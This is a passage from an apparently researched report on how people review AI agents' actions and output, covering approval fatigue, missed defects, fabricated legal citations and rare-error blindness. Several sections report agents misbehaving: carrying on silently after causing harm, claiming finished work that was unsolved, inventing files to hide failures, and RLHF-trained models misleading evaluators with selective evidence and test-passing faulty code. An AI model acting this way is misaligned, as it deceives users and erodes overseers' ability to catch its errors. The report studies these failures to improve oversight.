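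A plan is also about something the user already has an opinion on. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or was changing more than the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Developers can spot the three most common problems by comparing a plan with what they wanted, but to spot a destructive command, they have to know what it does and what it will affect on that machine.

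Rejecting a plan is also more rewarding than refusing a command, because the developer says what is wrong and gets a better plan, while refusing a command mostly delays the work. And a plan comes at a natural pause, perhaps once per task, whereas requests to approve commands interrupt the developer in the middle of something else.

However, the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. Plans may be wrong more often than commands are dangerous, a rejection may only mean that the user changed their mind about a detail, and people who ask an agent for a plan usually want to discuss it. Anthropic planted no faulty plans, so its data cannot show how many bad ones users accept.

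Even careful people divide their attention this way. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, yet 61% of them often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running privileged commands or reading files that contain passwords. The figure for less careful code reviewers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file, were less likely to skip close review for four of the seven types of action in the survey, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that how carefully someone does one kind of review is a weak predictor of how carefully they do another.

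### What people say about cutting back

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users of generative AI to recall times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. Most said they looked closely at important work and let unimportant work through. They also checked less when they were in a hurry, when the task bored them and when the AI had done well before. One remembered inspecting the AI's work at first and then concluding, "Okay, I can offload this." One participant saw a downside to relying on AI but expected to fall behind people who used it.

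Deadlines can lead people to skip review entirely. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they had three hours to deliver something, so they tested whether the code worked and shipped it without reading any of it. Another objected to approval prompts, saying that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* could work with an agent without evaluating its output. One described long exchanges of little more than "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had failed. Another watched YouTube while the agent worked. Some knew they were not checking, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only afterwards. One said that on a busy day they might not notice they had stopped thinking about the output, and another noticed only when an AI cited an article that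 did not exist.

Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment because twelve interviews can't show how common such lapses are, and because people can't reliably report what they failed to notice. In the experiment, 36 people each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but had a defect that broke one of the requirements. Participants had been warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

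In 65 of the 71 cases, these people did more than run the compulsory checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes when they missed a defect and 10.8 minutes when they fixed it, yet their confidence was almost the same. A reviewer who has gone from reading to skimming may therefore not notice the change.

### How skipping teaches itself

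A person who skips a check saves time immediately. If an error gets through, the harm may appear much later, affect someone else or never be traced to the skipped check. Most people who skip checks therefore see no bad result, even when the agent is not especially reliable.

Suppose an agent makes an error that matters in 2% of its outputs, and that a person who skips the check ever finds out about one such error in four. Each skipped check then has a 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5% chance of leading to trouble that the person notices. The chance of noticing no trouble at all in 50 skipped checks is

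0.995^50 ≈ 0.78.

So about 78% of people who skip 50 checks see nothing go wrong. But this agent makes one error per 50 outputs on average, and more than half of those people have let at least one through. A person would have to skip about 138 checks to have an even chance of noticing a problem.

Skipping checks without seeing trouble is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. If the agent erred in only 0.5% of its outputs, 94% of people would see no trouble in 50 skipped checks, which is not very different from 78%. Even if it erred in 10% of its outputs, 28% of people would see no trouble, and their own experience would give them good reason to recommend skipping checks to colleagues.

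The one-in-four figure is an assumption, and the true share depends on the kind of error. People usually notice when an agent deletes their files, but a wrong number in a report or a leaked password is much harder to spot. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 83% of users whose awareness was known had noticed the harm immediately. This must overstate how often users notice, because people rarely file a public report about damage they never discovered. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened, so users could not count on it to warn them.

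The 22% who do see something go wrong presumably become more careful, but perhaps not for long. In some tasks in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent's code visibly failed the supplied checks. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Only six people were in the second group, and the tasks varied a great deal in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, one success undoes much of the caution that follows a failure, and a fairly good agent succeeds dozens of times between failures.

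Hearing about other people's failures may do even less to make people careful. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

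### Sensible economy or a failing

People who stop checking may be behaving reasonably, because below the break-even error rate, checking takes more time than it saves. With permission prompts, for example, people in Yan's study who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each decision. If a harmful action takes ten hours to put right, a reviewer who catches every one breaks even only when at least one request in 4,500 is harmful. For a reviewer who catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the rate must be at least one in about 600. A developer whose agent works on backed-up files in an isolated environment could use these figures to defend approving requests without checking them, especially since prompts also break concentration.

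People also appear to be somewhat sensible about what they check closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges more closely, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The experienced Claude Code users who approve more actions automatically also interrupt the agent more often. Dissanayake and colleagues accept that constant vigilance would defeat the purpose of delegating, and that many of their participants had good reasons for checking less.

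This defence requires people to cut back on review in the right places, and the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little sign that they do. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not make up for it with other safeguards, as none of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards showed a reliable link. These developers also tended to look less closely at the requests that still reached them. A reviewer using time well would instead check documentation and test scripts less closely, and use the time saved to examine the few actions that could do lasting damage.

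Approving actions through a blanket rule makes this worse. A person who clicks through prompts one at a time can still stop at an alarming one, as some of the testers did even after 50 prompts, but a blanket rule removes the alarming prompts along with the tedious ones. The developer usually sets the rule once, during a harmless task, and it still applies when the agent later works with customer data or a live system. The time saved may have been worth the risk when the developer wrote the rule but not a month later, and no prompt appears that would lead the developer to reconsider.

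People who approve everything do not seem to have decided to trust the agent, either. Another group in Yan's study, 35 people, set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "allow" for only ten, so nearly all of them wanted to decide case by case. Yet they approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that reached them, or 67%, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules and decided on every action individually. Yan did not assign everyone to the groups at random and cannot say why the rule-setters were more lenient.

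Some permission systems predict what a user would allow from what the user has allowed before. Based on their interviews, Salerno and colleagues warn that if many of those earlier approvals came from people who were tired or running late, such a system will treat the approvals as real preferences and stop prompting those people about actions they had never considered.

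## What reviewers miss when they do look at finished work

After clicking through an agent's permission prompts, a person still has to decide whether the finished work is right. Finished work is easier to check than a run in progress, but in some experiments people miss about half of the errors, even when they know the work may be wrong and set out to check it.

What they find depends largely on how they check. Suppose a parent asks an agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets, if they visit four times a year. The agent returns a dollar figure and a short explanation. The parent can check it in any of these ways:

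| Way of checking | What it takes | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the task | About as long as doing it by hand | Almost any, including options the agent never considered | Mistakes the reviewer makes too |
| Test the output | Seconds once a test exists, but a good test takes time to write | Results that break a rule someone thought to test | Correct arithmetic on a wrong price |
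| Trace claims to their sources | Minutes per claim | Invented or misread facts | Facts the agent left out |
| Read the agent's account | A minute for a summary, much longer for a full trace | A bad plan or a missing step | Steps the agent misreports |
| Judge by appearance | Seconds | Implausible, incomplete or off-topic answers | Any error that looks ordinary |

Except for redoing the task from the original question, these checks all start from the agent's answer and mostly repeat its steps. If the agent overlooked a discount for local residents, the prices will still add up to its total, and each will still match a web page. But redoing the task uses up the time the agent saved, and a parent who has already seen the agent's figure may not be an independent check. Mitchell and colleagues point to research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they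 see it before forming their own.

### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

The aquarium question comes from an experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of Magentic-UI. This Microsoft Research agent operates a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

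In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together failed 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts at the aquarium question. These failure rates reflect both the agent's mistakes and the person's failure to catch them. The marking was generous, because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

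The errors were small and easy to overlook. The failed pizza order also called for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

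The second study tested whether a better summary would help. Participants judged finished answers using three displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognised wrong answers in nine of 23 judgements (39%) with the flowchart, 12 of 23 (52%) with the written explanation and 15 of 23 (65%) with the checklist. Each display was used with different questions, and some of these may have been harder than others. The checklist also took the longest, at about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the explanation.

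In the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this new display with the original. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old, an effect size of −0.65. (An effect size is a difference divided by the typical spread of the results. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) The time saved across all answers was smaller, with an effect size of −0.29. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, an effect size of 0.18. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven with the new display and 3.6 with the old, an effect size of 0.85.

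The averages reported by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both the old display and the new one. Accuracy improved only on correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old display. The redesign made participants faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors.

With so few participants, all these effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect on speed (−0.65) runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors starts at 0.01, just above zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

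The green ticks on the checklist may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a tick.

### Why a sensible process makes a wrong answer convincing

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. Comparing the agent's steps with one's own does catch some errors. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, which the question required.

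A wrong answer often comes from a sensible step done badly. A sensible way to answer the aquarium question is to look up the prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the price of the passes. An agent that makes up the child's price follows the same steps as one that finds it, so a summary of the steps looks the same. The flowchart emphasised the process most, and participants recognised the fewest wrong answers with it.

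A process that looks reasonable is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. A reviewer who treats it as near proof is far too confident, even if they have read and understood the process.

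Supporting evidence can mislead people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing all the information they would have relied on themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people judged a chatbot accurate because it wrote fluently or merely included citations. People also tend to check whatever is easiest. In the last study, many participants confirmed the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text beside it, which gave them some reason to feel thorough, but they missed an error elsewhere.

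An agent's account also gives little sign of what the agent failed to look for. One participant described "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search" and having no way to check.

Participants also used the process to find errors and felt lost without it, so hiding it would not solve the problem. They returned to the original trace eight times when using the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the written explanation. Participants liked the full trace least, but those who ranked the displays for checking put it first on average. Reviewers seem to need the detail of individual steps and a way to reach the few that matter without reading the rest.

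### The shortcuts of experienced developers

Software developers have an advantage over the parent with the aquarium tickets because they can run the agent's work and see what happens, but they also have far more to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

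The developers found agents' code slow to review because they had not written it. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent "quite a bit of time" working out where to change a font size. When a developer asks for a correction, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read everything again.

Many developers therefore check the plan instead of the code. They have often put a lot of work into the plan, and if it looks right, they assume the agent followed it. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. A developer who does this can catch a misunderstanding of the task but will miss anywhere the agent departed from the plan or carried it out badly, much as participants in the browser studies missed the invented ticket price.

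Others rely on tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results. Reading a list of passes and failures is much quicker than reading code, and a failed test shows the developer where to look. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. The tests would then be the only check, and developers sometimes have the agent write those too. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement can write the same misunderstanding into the test, and the code will pass. Even tests written by people can miss defects, as the supplied checks did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

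An agent's decision that it has finished is even weaker evidence. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports on 1,750 runs in which four models attempted 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run but, according to an external check, solved the task in only 44% of them. Jarmak also writes that a reviewer who sees passing tests and a short list of changes may still not know whether the tests covered the behaviour that matters, or whether the riskiest decisions are visible in the changes.

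Some developers skim for anything odd, such as a function that seems unnecessary. When the work is outside their expertise, they tend to defer to the agent. One developer, who had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." But a newcomer to a language can judge little more than whether the code looks plausible.

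Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The developers did not use them everywhere. One developer read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because coworkers made decisions based on that developer's understanding of it. Another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration.

### How much agent code developers keep

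Session logs give a broader picture than interviews. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to share them. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in commits, the changes saved to a project's permanent record. Developers deleted about 30% of the agents' code, and they or the agent overwrote most of the other uncommitted code.

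In the sessions that used Claude Code, developers corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. The share rises to 50.2% when interruptions are included. These developers were clearly paying attention, but the figures include only problems they noticed, and someone can report that a program crashed without having read any of its code. Similarly, the 59.4% is the share of code that developers kept, and they may have examined less than that.

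Baumann and colleagues also ran an automated security scanner on the code before and after each commit. When agents had written at least 99% of the committed code, a practice known as vibe coding, the scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. The rate was 0.12 when people had written all of the code and 0.15 when they had shared the work with an agent. Developers objected about equally often when vibe coding and when sharing the work, so frequent objections were not enough to keep the vulnerabilities out. A security hole usually doesn't stop a program from working, so a developer who judges code by running it has no reason to object. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent, because people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects.

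Over the eight months of data, the share of sessions with vibe coding rose from under 20% to more than 50%, while the rate of interruptions stayed about the same. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code when vibe coding and 56% when sharing the work with it. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better code or less scrutiny, and the logs don't record how long anyone spent reading. The rising approval rates in *Habituation at the Gate* suggest less scrutiny, but approvals are also an indirect measure. Developers now have far more agent code to read, but it is uncertain whether they spend less time on each line.

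### Fabricated citations and the check that takes minutes

Code can be hard to review, but anyone can check whether a court case exists. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The story became famous, so lawyers have had ample warning since.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By November 23, 2026, it had reached 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve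 licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In a sample of 114 lawyers' cases, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that nearly all came from solo practices or small firms. Charlotin also lists two specialist legal research products, CoCounsel and LexisNexis, as the source of invented cases in several decisions from April 2026.

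The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and doubts that the problem was ever large. Some of the decline may disappear as the database grows. The quarterly figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, although the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin evidently keeps finding older cases and will probably find more from recent months. The database also can't include fabrications that no judge or opponent noticed.

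Checking that a cited case exists is free. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs a website where anyone can paste in a citation and look it up. At a minute per citation, checking a brief with 20 citations would take 20 minutes. For longer documents, the project offers software that compares every citation with a collection of more than 18 million.

Lawyers skip the check partly because they assume someone else has done it. Vice Chancellor Lori Will described one such failure in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery case. The plaintiffs' lawyer used a generative AI tool to revise a brief and filed it on January 22, 2026. Five days later, the other side pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The lawyer admitted not verifying the citations before filing and attributed the oversight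 to a paralegal's review.

The lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day that removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. The brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always share its financial interests. The decision exists, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit, and Will found no such idea in it. The lawyer assured the court in a further letter that the authorities were real and supported the arguments.

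Will ruled that lawyers can't delegate the duty of checking to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. The lawyer had to explain how the firm had checked the citations and say whether they had personally read the decisions before filing the correction. Brinsa notes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) that an opinion on sanctions followed on November 13.

A citation lookup would have exposed the fictitious cases in the first brief, but it would have shown *Perconti* as a genuine decision. Hicks sorts AI's legal errors by the check that catches them. A lookup catches cases that don't exist. A citator tracks how later courts have treated a decision, so it catches cases they have overturned. Someone has to read a real decision to discover that it doesn't support the argument, and a lawyer has to know both the client and the case to recognise an argument that harms the client.

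The penalties for skipping these checks vary widely. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, one court ordered an Alabama lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing counsel had spent on AI fabrications. In Delaware's federal court, Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) did not sanction a lawyer who had filed erroneous AI-drafted arguments "without proper review", but warned that another incident might bring sanctions. A lawyer who expects only a warning has less reason to spend 20 minutes looking up citations, and even less to spend an afternoon reading the cases.

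## Why the errors of better agents can be harder to catch

An AI tool that stops inventing court cases but still misdescribes real ones makes fewer errors than before, though the remaining errors take a lawyer longer to find. A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of the better tool's errors.

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, for several reasons. Reviewers come to trust the agent, and they stop expecting errors because errors become rare. The errors that remain look more like correct work, and the newest models show less of their reasoning. The evidence for these effects ranges from dozens of experiments to almost none. Even if all of them are real, fewer errors may still get through with a better agent, because it makes fewer.

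### People miss what they seldom find

Psychologists have mostly used pictures to study how rarity affects people's ability to find targets. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images a little like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, baggage scans and skin lesions. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. According to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that readers of mammograms missed 30% of cancers during clinical work but 12% of the same cancers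 in a test where cancers were common.

One kind of target can be far rarer than targets in general. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted items that appeared in more than 1% of searches 92% of the time, but spotted the 30 items that appeared in less than 0.15% of searches only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may be because players didn't know what the rarest items looked like. Agents also make many kinds of error, so a reviewer who finds a mistake every week may see a given kind only once a year.

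Rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were about as good at telling them from other items (an effect size of 0.13, which could be due to chance), but much more reluctant to report one (an effect size of 1.80). Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

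The reluctance is reasonable, and the reasoning behind it applies to text as much as to pictures. Suppose wrong numbers in a report look odd nine times as often as right ones. If half of all the numbers are wrong, one that looks odd has a 90% chance of being wrong. If only one in a hundred is wrong, that chance falls to about 8%, and a busy reviewer will probably let the odd-looking number pass.

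The miss rates may not apply to text or code. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for tools among photographs of other objects. Ten of them missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when only 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4% and 10% in the same two conditions, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidently, many people noticed the tool just after pressing the key for "absent". They spent under three seconds on each picture, whereas someone reviewing a contract or code changes usually has minutes and can go back. Clicking through approval prompts is much more like the experiment, so the miss rates are probably a better guide to approvals than to the review of finished work.

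Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the effect. Many of them tell people after every answer whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in those experiments, probably because people keep hearing that they were right to report nothing. A reviewer of an agent's work seldom gets an immediate verdict. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way, widening a category as clear examples of it become rare. A reviewer who did this would start treating trivial flaws as errors. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies reported larger effects, a sign of publication bias. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, although its task was fairly easy.

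Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for training AI systems. In one experiment, when 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Pooling several people's judgements didn't reduce misses in this case, though it did at nearly every other level of rarity. If five people each independently miss a target 55% of the time and the majority decides, the group will miss it 59% of the time. Taking a closer look whenever one person flags an item would avoid this problem but produce more false alarms.

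Errors were common in the experiments by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, yet participants missed about half of them or more, so rarity is not the only reason people miss errors. If rarity also affects people who read code and reports, reviewers catch a smaller share of errors in a good agent's ordinary work than these participants did.

### Do people doze off next to a good tool?

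The main experiment on trust predates today's chatbots. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants for a software job were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so each applicant had a real mathematics score against which the recruiter's decision could be checked.

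Some recruiters worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an algorithm. Those who saw recommendations read in their instructions that the algorithm was right in more than 99%, about 85% or about 75% of cases, depending on their group. After 12 practice applications with feedback, each recruiter judged 32 more without it. The results in the table are adjusted for differences between the recruiters and exclude 19 who failed an attention check.

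| Algorithm's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% one, a difference very unlikely to be chance. The evidence that the better algorithm made recruiters less accurate is much weaker. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p is about 0.5). The gap was larger on a score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but still only borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

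Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85%-accurate algorithm would have done far better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy to 74%. The table shows that these recruiters overruled the algorithm on about 26 of every 100 applications. To reach 74%, they must have corrected about eight of its mistakes and introduced about 18 of their own. They missed about half of the algorithm's 15 errors, but rejecting its correct advice reduced accuracy more. Even the recruiters who knew that their algorithm was almost always right overruled it 15% of the time.

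By the same calculation, recruiters would have corrected about 24 of the 75% algorithm's 25 errors. That is hard to believe, since recruiters were right 72% of the time on their own. The averages therefore aren't enough to work out how much the catch rate fell with the better algorithm.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. Besides giving a different percentage, the instructions described the better algorithm as performing "very well" instead of "well" and as making "a few" mistakes instead of "some", so the wording could have caused the effect. Collins suggested a replication with different combinations of the wording, but none appears to have followed. Collins is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort, which is the most directly relevant to whether people check.

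The experiment tested a mathematical model in which a reviewer checks only when the risk of an error justifies the effort. Suppose checking takes a tenth of the effort that a wrong decision would waste. If the tool errs 15% of the time, the reviewer checks everything and gets every decision right. If it errs 5% of the time, the reviewer checks nothing and 5% of the decisions are wrong, so the better tool produces worse results. This result depends on Dell'Acqua's assumption that a check always finds the error. In Lijo's model, checks can miss errors, and as the agent improves, the number of uncaught errors stays the same until checking is no longer worthwhile, then falls.

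Relying on AI can also work well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI teammates. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with just over a third for the people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on each team. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both of the AIs' answers. But people could compare the two AI answers and often chose the right one, whereas someone who reviews a single agent's report has nothing to compare it with.

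Users may also become less cautious as an agent improves, because it stops making the mistakes on easy tasks that do most to keep them cautious. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a model was less accurate after it made errors on easy tasks than after it made errors on hard ones.

### The errors that remain look right

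The catch rate can fall even if the reviewer is as careful as ever. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. Eighty are crude, such as a missing page or a total in the wrong currency, and the reviewer catches 95% of them. The other 20 are subtle enough to look right, and the reviewer catches 20% of those. The reviewer catches 76 crude errors and four subtle ones, a catch rate of 80%.

The developer then eliminates all the crude errors and half of the subtle ones, leaving ten errors. The reviewer catches two of them. The catch rate has dropped from 80% to 20%, although the reviewer is as good at finding each kind of error as before. A manager who looked only at the catch rate might conclude that the reviewer had become lazy. Subtle errors also take more expertise to recognise, and reviewers may lose that expertise if they no longer do the work themselves.

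Crude errors may disappear first as agents improve, because developers can more easily fix the errors that they and their users notice. There is little direct evidence for this, though, and agents that are very good at hard tasks still make some silly mistakes.

There is better evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they like more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how this affected people's ability to spot errors. Some people judged answers to questions about a long text and others judged computer programs, with three to ten minutes for each. RLHF did not make the models better at either task, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage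 points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people tried, although nobody had trained them to deceive. The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to current agents, but the incentive to seem right remains wherever developers reward approval.

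Mitchell and colleagues cite more recent work in which agents also misled users, hiding their failure to complete a task by inventing files, giving unsupported results or using a different source from the one requested. They also cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily. These studies show why an agent's account of its work can mislead a reviewer, but they don't compare weaker agents with stronger ones.

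Mitchell and colleagues suggest that poor review could make later agents harder to review. A tired user glances at a fluent summary and approves the plan. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next version. That version produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easier to skim, so users approve faster and the developer collects still worse training data. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a developer rewards approval as a stand-in for correct work that somebody has examined.

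This feedback loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential" and have not measured. Parts of it have some support. Wen and colleagues showed that training on approval can make errors more convincing, and several studies have found that users approve more as they gain experience with agents. But nobody has shown the whole loop at work in a product. Developers can weaken it by also using tests, or by checking whether users later undo what they approved. Training on feedback from other AI systems, which has become more common, would give less weight to approvals from tired users, but also to those from careful ones. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for the loop by tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue.

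### Less reasoning to read

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A reviewer can still see which files the model opened and what it wrote, but may not see why it rejected an alternative.

The loss of visible reasoning matters more for some errors than for others. If an agent gives the wrong price for an aquarium ticket, a reviewer can look the price up without knowing how the agent arrived at it. If the agent wrongly decided that a discount did not apply, the trace may not mention the discount at all. Visible reasoning is not a complete safeguard either, because the reasons an agent states may not be the ones that led to its actions. The institute's work mainly concerns AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and it is still unknown how much the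 loss of visible reasoning lowers a human reviewer's catch rate.

### Whether more errors escape

A reviewer who catches a smaller share of a better agent's errors may still let fewer errors through, because the agent makes fewer. If an agent errs in 10% of its outputs and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 2% of the outputs go out with an error. If a better agent errs in 1% of its outputs and the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors, 0.8% go out with an error.

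With an improvement this large, bad reviewing can't cancel out the gain. If the reviewer of the better agent stopped checking altogether, errors would escape in 1% of outputs, half the old figure. The same holds whenever an agent's error rate falls below the rate at which errors used to escape. Worse reviewing can outweigh a smaller improvement. If the error rate fell only from 10% to 4% and the catch rate dropped from 80% to 20%, errors would escape in 3.2% of outputs instead of 2%. Keeping the catch rate at 80% would prevent this, but finding each error takes more attention as errors become rarer.

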